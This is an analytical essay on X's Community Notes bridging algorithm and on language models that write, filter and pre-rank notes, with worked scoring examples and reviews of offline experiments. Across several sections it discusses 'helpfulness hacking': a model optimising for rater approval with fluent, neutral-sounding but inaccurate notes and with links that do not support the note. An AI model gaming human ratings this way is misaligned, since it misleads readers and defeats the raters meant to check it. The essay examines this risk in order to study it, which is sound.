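# AI-Written and AI-Ranked Community Notes: Does Agreement Across Divided Raters Still Signal Quality?

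## How community notes work and where language models now enter

A community note is a short correction or piece of context, with a link to a source, that appears under a social media post. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. The public sees a note only if raters who have usually disagreed with one another agree that it is helpful, so a simple majority is not enough. Researchers call this ranking method bridging. X, formerly Twitter, developed it, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted versions of it. Since September 2025, X has also let language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, propose notes. By May 2026, they were writing roughly half of the notes that X's users saw.

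### From a doubtful post to a visible note

Any X user with a verified phone number can request a note from a post's menu. When X introduced the feature, it allowed each account up to five requests a day, with more for people whose requests led to helpful notes. X also picks up indirect signs of doubt, such as users replying to a post to ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. Both the requests and these signs matter most to AI writers, because X uses them to build the feeds that supply AI writers with posts. Human contributors, the people enrolled in the programme, start by rating other people's notes and have to earn the ability to write their own. They can then write notes on any post.

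The writer then drafts the note. For notes submitted through its developer interface, X sets a 280-character limit, requires a link to a source, and asks the writer to classify the post as misleading or not misleading.

After a note is submitted, raters mark it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add reasons such as weak sourcing or a missed point. If an AI account wrote it, a line of purple text on the rating form identifies the note as AI-generated. X's algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and scores the note on the approval that those viewpoints do not explain.

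A note has one of three statuses, depending on its ratings. "Currently Rated Helpful" means X shows the note to everyone under the post. "Currently Rated Not Helpful" means raters have rejected it. "Needs More Ratings" covers every other note. In practice, it takes about five ratings to reject a note and ten to show one, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X.

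Most notes never get a verdict. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, put the undecided share at 88% of all notes in October 2026, barely changed in three years. Some of these notes have too few raters. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that others have plenty of ratings, even mostly favourable ones, but the favourable ratings come from one political side, so the algorithm leaves the notes undecided in case the other side later agrees. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. The remaining 46% had enough ratings in number to qualify but no consensus, so more raters would probably not clear the whole backlog.

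Notes that get a verdict usually get it quickly, at a median of about six hours after submission in the R Street data, but the verdict can change. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes one note whose verdict did. The note refuted a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed it on the day of the post, and it reached helpful status about three hours later. Then a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note not helpful. About a day later, the note was undecided again and no longer visible to the public. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the channel's subscribers caused the change.

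### Why platforms adopted the method, and what shown notes do

The idea for Community Notes dates from the end of 2019. *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), an interview with the team that built the system, describes three problems with the alternatives at the time, in-house moderation teams and partnerships with professional fact-checkers. Checking a claim often took days, small teams could not keep up with the volume, and many people did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Keith Coleman, who heads the product, considered the last problem probably the most important. Survey evidence supports him on distrust. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which half of American adults thought fact-checkers were biased, including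 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

The display rule responds directly to that distrust, but if raters from opposing camps cannot agree on any proposed note, X shows none, even when one of the notes is correct. Coleman defends this by arguing that a correction one side sees as unfair will not inform that side and may make the whole system less credible.

Once X shows a note, people share the post much less. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 that had a proposed note. X showed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison post from a weighted blend of posts whose notes never qualified, chosen so that its views, likes, replies and reposts matched the real post's up to the moment the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours,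 the noted posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts than their comparison posts. The reduction in likes was nearly as large, but new views were only 13.5% lower, so the notes seem to work mainly by changing what people do with a post they have seen.

Chuai and colleagues used a different design on a larger collection, 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired noted posts with similar posts that had no visible note and compared how reposting changed in each group when the note appeared. They estimated that notes reduced reposting by 61.2%. The gap between the 46% and 61% estimates may partly reflect the dates, since they also found that notes became more effective in the months after launch. The effect was weaker for political posts and for posts from accounts with large followings.

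Both teams find a much smaller reduction when they also count reposts made before the note appeared, 11.6% for Slaughter and colleagues and 14.9% for Chuai and colleagues. The reduction is smaller because notes arrive late. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but noted posts had on average received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. They estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post, and that notes arriving after a day would have made no detectable difference.

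The other weakness is that many false posts show no note. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, examined posts on X with false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections and found that 93.1% of them had no note showing, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

Notes appear slowly and on few posts, which is the practical case for letting language models write them, since a model can draft a note within minutes and work continuously. However, both datasets behind the estimates of how notes affect sharing end more than a year before X admitted its first AI writer, so the estimates describe notes that human contributors submitted.

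### From Birdwatch to AI writers

- January 2021: Twitter opens a pilot called Birdwatch with 500 participants. Notes sit on a separate website, and a note counts as valid if 84% of its raters find it helpful. Bridging comes later, once the team has enough ratings to test algorithms on.
- Late 2022: The company, under the new name Community Notes, begins to show notes underneath posts, first in the United States and then more widely.
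- 1 July 2025: X announces a pilot for AI writers. Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes* reports the initial terms: X will label the notes as AI-written and confine them to posts for which users have requested one.
- 2 September 2025: The first AI writer starts work.
- February 2026: X introduces collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, counted 19,146 versions of such notes, on 10,600 posts, by 5 May.
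- May 2026: Eight AI writers produce 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of the month, by the count of Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.
- September 2026: Six accounts that X itself operates write 55% of shown notes, according to DiResta.

According to the R Street Institute, AI accounts wrote 0.2% of all proposed notes in September 2025 and 12.7% in March 2026. Their share of shown notes has been well above their share of proposed notes. In June 2026 the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, which X's own team built on Grok models, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown ones. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of shown notes, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and September 2026.

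### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta introduced its version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in April 2025, replacing its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Its publication rule closely resembles X's in requiring people who have disagreed in past ratings to agree that a note is helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company's description of the programme as of September 2026, contributors write and rate every note, with no provision for AI drafting. Notes are still published only in the United States, though tests are under way in sixteen Latin American countries. As on X, few notes are published. Meta said in September 2025 that it had published 6% of those written, as reported in Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. The midterms were the first nationwide American vote under the new arrangement, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s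 election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that some of the published notes were not fact checks.

YouTube began a pilot in June 2024, and TikTok launched its own version after Meta did. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, a December 2025 review by a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, mentions no AI drafting on either platform. Nearly all the evidence on AI-written notes therefore comes from X, which also publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code.

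### Writing, filtering and rating

A language model could do three quite different jobs in a system like this, and arguments about "AI fact-checking" often run them together.

A language model can research a post, draft a note and submit it, and people then treat the note as they would any other. X openly permits this, and anyone can apply to run an AI writer, subject to an entry test and a quota.

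A language model can filter what human raters see. The Community Writer contains models that choose which posts deserve a note, models that predict whether raters would find a draft helpful, and a model that withdraws a submitted note when its first few ratings are poor. X permits this as well. According to Miller and colleagues, in four weeks of June 2026 the Community Writer drafted notes on about 240,000 occasions and submitted something on about 40,000 of them, so software filtered out about five in six before any rater saw them. About 3,600 ended in a shown note.

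Finally, a language model could rate notes, with its ratings counting towards a note's status in place of a person's. X does not allow this. Its interface for AI writers has five functions, but none for rating notes: fetching posts, evaluating a draft, submitting a note, deleting a note, and reading the status and ratings of notes already submitted. An AI writer's account also cannot belong to an enrolled contributor. Miller and colleagues describe the principle as changing how notes are written but not how they are shown.

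No model can show the public a note unless people on both sides approve it. But a model that predicts human ratings and discards drafts predicted to fail already replaces raters for most drafts. Although it can only reject drafts, and only those from its own system, its rejections determine which notes people have the chance to agree on.

Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, explains the team's confidence in agreement in an interview with him and his colleagues. He says that raters who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. He was speaking of notes written by volunteers, but the Community Writer's main drafting model was trained on what raters previously found helpful, and its drafts then pass through filters tuned to the same target. The question is whether agreement between divided raters still shows that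 a note is accurate and worth reading when models write notes to win that agreement and other models choose which notes the raters see.

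## What agreement between opposed raters shows, and what an AI author changes

X uses a note's helpfulness score to decide whether to show it, so the value of agreement between opposed raters depends on what that score measures. The formula for the score has no term for who wrote the note, which helps the case for letting models write notes, but it also has no term for whether the note is true.

### The formula

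Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula while working at Twitter, and it remains the core of X's scoring. It predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm starts with only these ratings. It has no record of anyone's politics and doesn't read the note's text. It adjusts the terms on the right until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings.

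- The global mean is how readily raters in general mark notes helpful.
- The rater intercept is one person's leniency. Someone who marks almost everything helpful has a high one, so their approval does little for any particular note.
- The rater factor and note factor are positions on a single line, with zero in the middle. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.
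- The note intercept is the approval left over once the other terms have done their work. This is the helpfulness score.

The algorithm fits the line that best explains which raters disagree with each other. On X that line mostly separates left from right, though nothing in the algorithm requires it to be political. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) treats raters below −0.15 as left-leaning and those above 0.15 as right-leaning. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compared the line with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it matched a left-right scale.

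X shows a note only if its score is at least 0.40, and rejects it if the score is −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay undecided. The 2022 paper uses these cut-offs, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses them to run the open-source version of the core model.

The algorithm runs the calculation twice. After the first run, it gives every note a provisional verdict and drops raters whose early ratings matched those verdicts less than 66% of the time. It also drops the ratings of people whose own notes did badly. The second run uses the remaining ratings. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. X has since added further checks, including a minimum margin of helpful ratings and a rule that a note's factor can be no more than 0.5 from zero.

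### Three notes worked through

Suppose the global mean and all rater intercepts are zero, every rater is at either +1 or −1, and ten people rate each of three notes.

Note A has ten raters, all at +1, and all of them mark it helpful. Note B has nine raters at +1, who mark it helpful, and one at −1, who marks it not helpful. Note C has five raters on each side, and four on each side mark it helpful. Note A ranks first by simple approval, with 100%, followed by B with 90% and C with 80%.

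The predicted rating is the note's intercept plus its factor for a rater at +1, and the intercept minus the factor for a rater at −1. Note B's ratings are 1 from the +1 side and 0 from the −1 side, so its intercept and factor are both 0.5. Note C has 80% approval on both sides, which gives an intercept of 0.8 and a factor of 0. Whenever both sides have rated a note, its score in this simplified setting is the midpoint between their two approval rates. This holds regardless of how many raters each side has, so nine supporters on one side count for no more than a single opponent on the other.

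When a side has few raters, each of them has a lot of influence on the score. If Note B's one rater at −1 had marked it helpful, its score would have been 1 instead of 0.5.

Note A's ratings do not determine its score. Its intercept and factor must add up to 1, but with no ratings from the other side, the approval could be all quality, all partisanship or any mixture of the two. The algorithm resolves this by penalizing values other than zero, and the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). Explaining approval by viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by helpfulness, so Note A's approval goes mostly into its factor. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

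| Note | Simple approval | Score with no penalty | Score with penalties of 0.15 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten of ten, all on one side | 100% | undetermined | 0.17 |
| B: nine of nine on one side, none of one on the other | 90% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| C: four of five on each side | 80% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The scores rank the notes in the opposite order from simple approval, but they can't be compared with the real cut-off of 0.40. In the full model, the global mean and the raters' leniency account for part of every helpful rating, which leaves less to attribute to the note, so a note like B would score lower than it does here. Its large factor could also exceed X's limit.

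### Why a note with few ratings scores low

As a side effect, the penalty pulls every score towards zero, which is called shrinkage. The penalty is equally strong however many ratings a note has, but each new rating adds evidence that counteracts it. Li and Bakker point out that notes with few ratings therefore get lower scores than their ratings alone would suggest.

The effect is easy to see with a larger penalty, such as 5. If raters on both sides approve a note unanimously and in equal numbers, its score after n ratings is n/(n + 5). That is 0.5 after five ratings and 0.8 after twenty, though nobody objected in either case.

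The figure of 5 is only for illustration. With the published penalty of 0.15, the same calculation gives 0.97 after five ratings, which is hardly any shrinkage. The effect is harder to estimate in the full model, which may also attribute a handful of helpful ratings to lenient raters or to viewpoint. Li and Bakker consider it serious enough to distort comparisons between notes submitted at different times, because later notes collect fewer ratings.

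### What a high score is evidence of

A high score means that raters approved of a note more than their leniency and their positions on the line can explain. The best early evidence on whether such a note is useful to readers comes from survey experiments that Wojcik and colleagues ran on Twitter users outside the programme. The researchers showed some respondents a tweet on its own and others the same tweet with its note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim.

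In December 2021, notes that the formula picked made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, while notes picked by the pilot's original 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. The formula's picks also seemed more helpful to both parties, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. But the team used this survey to choose among candidate algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a second survey in April 2022, after the team had chosen the formula, its picks reduced agreement by 26%. The April notes had to meet a lower threshold than the one for display, which may explain some of the difference.

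So the formula probably picked better notes than a supermajority vote, and the effect on agreement with the tweet did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with just under half of Republicans.

The weak point is that the study counts a note as informative if people who see it agree less with the tweet. Contributors had picked these tweets as misleading, so people who agreed less were probably closer to the truth. But a persuasive, mistaken note on an accurate tweet would also count as informative. According to the study's discussion of its limitations, "notes are not guaranteed to meet a minimum bar of accuracy".

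A correct, well-sourced note may also score badly because it is hard to read or sounds combative, as Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to find notes that are accurate and that people outside the writer's camp will also accept. The score combines these two qualities in one number, so nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

### Who counts as neutral

The score is what remains after subtracting the effect of viewpoint, so it depends on which viewpoint the algorithm treats as zero. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that ratings alone cannot determine that zero point.

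Notes B and C show why. If the raters are at +0.5 and −1.5 instead of +1 and −1, they are as far apart as before, and only the zero point has moved. Note B now needs an intercept of 0.75 and a factor of 0.5 to produce the same ratings, so its score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even though no rater has changed their mind. Note C stays at 0.8 because both sides like it equally and its factor is zero.

Moving the zero point can also reverse a ranking. Gamba and colleagues give an example with a left-leaning note of true quality 0.8, a right-leaning note of true quality 0.6, and three raters at −0.5, 0 and 2. Moving the zero point to 1 changes the estimated qualities to −0.2 and 1.6, respectively, while every rating stays the same. Any rightward shift of more than 0.1 puts the worse note ahead.

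The algorithm fits the ratings equally well wherever it places zero, so its penalties determine the zero point. Gamba and colleagues show that penalties of the kind X uses put it somewhere between true neutrality and the average rater's position. In simulations with equal penalties on raters' positions and notes' scores, it was about halfway between neutrality and the average rater when the pool's lean was mild. If the average rater leans right, right-leaning notes score higher than they deserve. The algorithm can be relied on to rank notes by true quality only if the average rater is neutral.

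How much this distorts scores on X is unclear. The proof assumes that ratings follow the formula and that a note's quality is unrelated to its political leaning. The simulations use artificial data and leave out X's additional checks. In simulations that generated ratings in three other ways, the zero point still followed the average rater, but in two of the three the ranking went wrong even with a neutral pool. Still, X's raters are volunteers, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be neutral on average. Dropping raters who often disagree with provisional verdicts also changes the average.

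One remedy is to require high approval from each side separately, which favours notes like C, whose scores hardly depend on the zero point. Another is to use information from outside the ratings, such as expert verdicts on a sample of notes, or whether a note cites sources. I expect the citation check to be less useful once models write the notes, since a model can attach a plausible link to anything.

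### Divides that the line leaves out

The formula can subtract only the disagreement that its single line captures. In 2022 Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second line improved predictions very little, though they expected to need more lines as the programme grew. But when Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) repeated the test in *Two Fault Lines*, using 55.7 million ratings from X's July 2026 data, a second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6% and a third by only 0.3%.

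Notes about COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine are at the far end of the second line, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that the line didn't just separate certain topics, they refitted the model without any notes on those two subjects. Raters' positions, learned from other topics, still predicted how they would rate COVID and Ukraine notes, and for both subjects the second line added more to the predictions than the first. This is good evidence that raters differ in a second lasting way, but weaker evidence that the difference is institutional trust, because the line from this test matched the original only loosely.

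The algorithm records agreement across a divide when a left-wing and a right-wing rater agree on a vaccine note, even if both trust health agencies. It doesn't do so when two conservatives with opposing views of those agencies agree on a note, although their agreement may be more surprising.

Notes that split raters on the second line are seldom shown. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had shown 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The most divisive notes also scored low in the two-line model, so the use of one line does not fully explain their low rate, and some may just be worse notes. It is mildly reassuring for readers that most shown notes do not hide a deep split over institutions. But some notes with such a split were still shown, and the display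 rule does not require agreement across it.

### The argument for letting models write and only people rate

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue for the arrangement that X has adopted. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X, so the paper is partly a company's argument for its own product, although it discusses the risks openly.

They argue that people's trust in community notes depends much more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. If models and people submit notes to the same pool, a diverse group of people can still decide which ones appear. Models can then supply speed and volume, while people contribute local knowledge, handle breaking news and write about things the models overlook. The ratings can also help train the models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

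X's team still holds this position. Miller and colleagues describe human contributors as the "core and ultimate authority" of the programme.

The argument is mainly about legitimacy, and it has some force there because a person who objects to a company deciding what is true has less to object to if other users make the final choice. Reliability is a separate matter, since people could keep trusting the process for the same reasons while the notes it approved became less accurate.

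For a fixed set of notes and ratings, the argument holds for reliability as well. Swapping the authors' names without changing any ratings would leave every score the same. A note that would have been good evidence from a volunteer is equally good evidence from a model. But an AI writer changes the set of notes.

### When the writer aims at the score

How strongly approval indicates that a note is accurate depends on what share of the proposed notes are accurate and how often raters approve inaccurate ones, and a writer can change both. The figures below are invented, with raters approving 60% of accurate notes in every case.

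| Writer | Proposed notes that are accurate | Inaccurate notes that raters approve | Shown notes that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 10% | 96% |
| More accurate | 95% | 10% | 99% |
| More persuasive | 80% | 30% | 89% |
| More accurate and more persuasive | 95% | 30% | 97% |

The raters and the algorithm are the same in every row. A more persuasive writer nearly triples the share of shown notes that are wrong, from 4% to 11%. A writer that is both more accurate and more persuasive leaves readers slightly better off than the baseline, even though its mistakes are three times as likely to be shown. AI writers could therefore improve the notes people see while making approval a poorer test of any doubtful note. If a writer proposes twice as many notes at the same error rate, readers also see twice as many mistakes.

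Human writers mostly do not seem to seek approval from both political sides, or at least do not get it. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fell on their author's own side of the political line. Among raters with a strong position, only 9.4% wrote notes that consistently stayed near the middle. So when a volunteer's note did win over the other side, its writer was usually not especially good at pleasing both. A model trained on past ratings learns what pleases both sides. It can also write several drafts and submit the one with the best predicted score, or choose posts on which raters agree more easily. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X showed 27% of notes about scams and fraud, but under 7% of those about immigration.

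Aiming at the score need not be harmful. If accuracy is the easiest way to win approval from people who disagree, a model that pursues approval will become more accurate. Raters respond to things associated with accuracy. Andreou and Sirivianos cite earlier work in which linking to an external source made the odds of a helpful rating 2.33 times higher, while linking to highly partisan sources lowered the odds. But raters can see a link immediately and have to read the source to know whether it supports the note. Unless enough of them check, a model under pressure to raise its score gains from including a link even if the source doesn't support the note.

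### Mistakes that both sides make

The formula removes errors that divide the two sides, but not errors they share. Suppose half of the raters on each side would approve a note on its merits, and fluent, neutral-sounding prose persuades another fifth of each side's raters. Approval rises from 50% to 70% on both sides. The factor stays at zero because the two sides still agree, so the whole increase goes into the helpfulness score. If the prose had appealed to only one side, half of the increase would have gone into the factor.

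Good writing has always helped a note, and probably should, since readers have to understand it. When volunteers wrote the notes, a careful tone and relevant sources took effort, and those who made that effort had often looked into the claim as well. A model can produce the tone without doing the research. Li and colleagues worry that more capable models could assemble a convincing body of evidence for nearly any claim. They also note that the algorithm's settings reflect the habits of human writers, and suggest that X might need to adjust them so that polished writing does not count for too much. In suggesting this, they concede that the scoring may have to take account of where a note came from.

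### Ratings that are not independent

Agreement is good evidence when people reach it separately. Suppose each of five raters has a 70% chance of noticing an error in a note. If they check the note independently, the chance that all five miss the error is about 0.24%. If they all rely on the same misleading source, or ask the same chatbot, the chance is 30%. In both cases, when all five miss the error, the algorithm receives five helpful ratings.

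Choosing raters with opposing politics addresses only the mistakes people share because they are on the same political side. Raters can also make the same mistake because they usually look at the same linked page. Li and Bakker add that someone who rates two notes on one post may judge the second using what they learned from the first. Organised campaigns are a cruder problem. Columbia Journalism Review reports at least twenty more cases in which the Telegram channel behind the Kennedy example, or a similar one, urged subscribers to rate notes.

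In the original design, Wojcik and colleagues measured a rater's reliability using only early ratings, made before the note had a verdict and before Twitter published other people's ratings. This stops raters from building a good record by copying. But raters still score higher when they agree with the eventual outcome, which gives them some reason to guess what others will think.

AI-written notes carry a further risk if raters also use AI to check them. Li and colleagues recommend such tools, including models that debate a note's merits for the rater, but they accept that the tools may make the same errors as the models that write notes. Raters on both sides could then accept the same false claim, and their agreement would add very little evidence that the note is accurate.

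### Four risks to look for in the evidence

Li and colleagues list four risks of their own proposal. They wrote before any AI writer had started work on X, so the risks can serve as predictions:

- Persuasive but inaccurate notes. Models that pursue helpfulness scores may learn to write notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong, which the paper calls "helpfulness hacking". Scores alone could never reveal this. It would take independent checks of accuracy, and the sign would be more errors among AI notes than among human notes with similar scores.
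- Discouraged writers. Volunteers may lose interest if a model usually gets there first. The paper suggests that raters might drift away as well. That would be the more serious loss, because raters who left mainly from one side would shift the average rater, and with it the scores of every note, including those that people wrote.
- Uniformity. AI notes may settle into one bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and more expressive human notes may lose out to it. Raters would then have several versions of much the same note to choose from, and their agreement would say less about whether a better one was possible.
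- Overloaded raters. Models can produce notes faster than people can rate them. If ratings per note fall, shrinkage lowers scores and more notes fail to reach the minimum number of ratings, so the first symptom should be a growing pile of undecided notes. Worse notes would get through only if hurried raters also became less careful.

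## Offline experiments with models as note writers and as stand-in raters

Researchers can test some of these risks without a live platform. They have a model write notes on old posts, then ask people to compare these notes with ones that volunteers wrote. People usually prefer the model's notes. Other experiments use a model to predict what people would think of a note, or to replace human raters altogether. Those results are more mixed, mainly because models agree with each other much more than people do.

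### Notes written by models and judged by people

Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2024) made an early and fairly careful comparison in *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*. They built MUSE, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4. MUSE searches the web, drops pages from publishers with poor accuracy ratings or a strong political bias, and has GPT-4 write a correction from the remaining pages.

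The researchers collected 247 posts from February 2021 to February 2023. Each had at least one note with a high helpfulness score (0.35 or more) and one with an average score (0.05 to 0.25). Ten fact-checking experts rated the notes and MUSE's responses without knowing which was which. MUSE could use only web pages that were online before the post, whereas the volunteers had written their notes an average of 14 hours after it. In a separate survey, 988 Americans each read one post with one response and rated how trustworthy the response was.

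| Response | Experts' score out of 10 | Explanation fully accurate | Readers' trust, compared with average-scoring notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 8.1 | 70% | 8% higher |
| High-scoring human notes | 6.3 | 55% | 10% higher |
| GPT-4 without search | 5.9 | 47% | 6% higher |
| Average-scoring human notes | 5.2 | 37% | – |

The experts clearly rated MUSE highest, but the two rows for human notes are more relevant to whether agreement signals quality. The experts judged notes more accurate when divided raters had jointly found them helpful, so the helpfulness score did track accuracy when volunteers wrote the notes. It did so only loosely, since the experts found something wrong with the explanation in nearly half of the high-scoring notes. Some of that may be disagreement over what counts as an error, because the experts agreed only moderately with one another on overall quality and less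 on most of the accuracy questions.

About half of the links from GPT-4 without search led to pages that did not exist, and the experts rated it far below MUSE, yet readers trusted the two almost equally. Only MUSE's corrections measurably changed what readers believed, raising their recognition that a post was misleading from 4.5 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. But ratings on X are closer to ratings of trust than to measures of belief, so they may also fail to separate well-researched notes from persuasive ones with invented sources.

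Newer models still need the search step. In a later revision of the paper, Zhou and colleagues found that 43% of the references GPT-5.5 gave without web access were dead or irrelevant, compared with 2% for MUSE.

The study hardly tests whether MUSE would leave an accurate post alone, because the experts judged that 94% of the posts contained something false or misleading and only 3% were fully accurate.

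Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *GITSEARCH*, looked at how a model should decide what to search for. Their system, GitSearch, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the post, along with any undecided notes on it, and lists what is missing or in dispute, such as a vague reference or a claim with no evidence.
2. A model with web access searches for those points and writes up what it finds.
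3. A model without web access condenses the write-up into a note. Its instructions are to leave out anything the write-up doesn't support and to cite only links that appear there.

One post claimed that Democrats had voted for the government to publish child abuse images. The first step detected that the post did not identify the bill, and the search found that it was the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which explicitly prohibits releasing such material.

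Singh and colleagues tested GitSearch on 488 posts about American politics from May to September 2025, each with a human note that X had shown. Two evaluators compared notes on 100 of them. They preferred GitSearch's note to the human one 69% of the time, mostly because it gave more of the necessary context; the two were about equally accurate. GitSearch's notes were longer, but length did not explain the preference. GitSearch also won 59% of its comparisons with the same model searching without a list of gaps, so some of the benefit comes from how the search is organised.

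These results are good, but the evidence is thin. The two evaluators judged different sets of 50 posts, so every comparison depends on one person's opinion, and two people can't represent a divided pool of raters. GitSearch also had the advantage of searching the web long after the volunteers had written their notes. All the AI systems in the test cited sources that leaned left of centre on average. An evaluator who checks only whether a source is credible may not mind, but some right-leaning raters on X probably would.

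### Feedback for human writers

A model can also comment on a note and leave the writing to a person. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) tested this as a cheap substitute for pairing writers with opposing politics. In the study, 893 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each wrote a note on one of 40 political posts. GPT-4 then argued against the note, supported it or merely rephrased it, and the writer had seven minutes to revise. Another 1,354 Democrats and Republicans rated the original and revised notes.

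According to the abstract, argumentative feedback brought the largest gains. But in the supplement's simple comparison of the randomly assigned groups, writers who saw counterarguments did worse than those who saw only a paraphrase of their own note. Their odds of a better result were roughly half as high with Democratic raters and 28% lower with Republican raters. Supportive feedback made no clear difference with either group of raters.

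The claim in the abstract comes from a different analysis, which measures how closely each revised note resembled the feedback. Notes that resembled it more were more likely to improve, and this relationship was strongest for argumentative feedback. But writers chose how much of the feedback to use, so those who used a lot of it may just have been more careful. The gap between argumentative and neutral feedback in this analysis was also small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a model that argues with writers would improve their notes on average, though it might help writers who are willing to use its feedback.

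### Predicting which note raters will like

MUSE and GitSearch produce one note and leave people to judge it. Supernotes, a system from 2025 whose developers include a member of X's Community Notes team, adds a stand-in rater, which is a model that predicts how people would rate a note. It works on posts that already have several proposed notes:

1. A language model merges the existing notes into many different candidate notes.
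2. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings from X, predicts how a varied set of raters would rate each candidate.
3. The bridging formula combines those predictions into a predicted helpfulness score, as it would with real ratings.
4. The system keeps the candidate with the highest predicted score.

The developers then asked participants to compare the winning candidate, the Supernote, with the best existing human note on each of 100 posts. Participants chose the Supernote about three times in four. In a follow-up experiment, participants also rated Supernotes as more helpful than ordinary summaries written by a model. This suggests that some of the Supernotes' helpfulness comes from how the system produces and selects candidates, not just from a model's ability to summarise.

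Singh and colleagues' results fit with this. For one comparison, they ran a simplified version of Supernotes that summarises existing notes but has no model to predict ratings. Their evaluators gave its notes 3.14 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly below the 3.36 for human notes. The posts, models and judges all differed from those in the original experiment, so this evidence is only suggestive. Merging notes was also limited in practice because only 54% of the test posts had any undecided notes to merge.

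When a system picks the draft with the highest predicted score, that prediction tends to be too high. Suppose a system writes 100 drafts that would all actually score 0.35, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest of the 100 predictions will be about 0.48, which is well above X's cut-off of 0.40 even though none of the drafts would reach it. The overestimate tends to grow as the system writes more drafts.

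The error in this example is random, so its only harm is false optimism, which real ratings soon correct. Systematic errors are more worrying. If the predicting model overrates a confident tone, for instance, the system will keep choosing confident drafts. The Supernotes experiment partly guards against this because people judged the final notes. But they judged which note was more helpful, and readers who don't check the sources may also overrate a confident tone.

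### Simulated crowds

Supernotes learns about raters from their past ratings. A simpler method is to describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer as that person would. Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, tried this on an earlier experiment in which people judged whether political and social statements were true. They created 50 agents with profiles based on the original participants, including age, education, party and views on issues such as the border wall. Ten agents judged each of 70 statements, and each agent chose one web page as evidence and read a summary of it before judging. The researchers repeated the exercise with three small open models.

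The table below compares a typical individual's judgement with a whole group's averaged judgement, using a true-or-false scale. The figures for individuals are averages of the study's separate results for men and women. An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Judges | Typical individual correct | Group correct | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 89% | 0.15 |
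| Llama 3.1 agents | 93% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Mistral agents | 88% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 agents | 88% | 89% | 0.93 |

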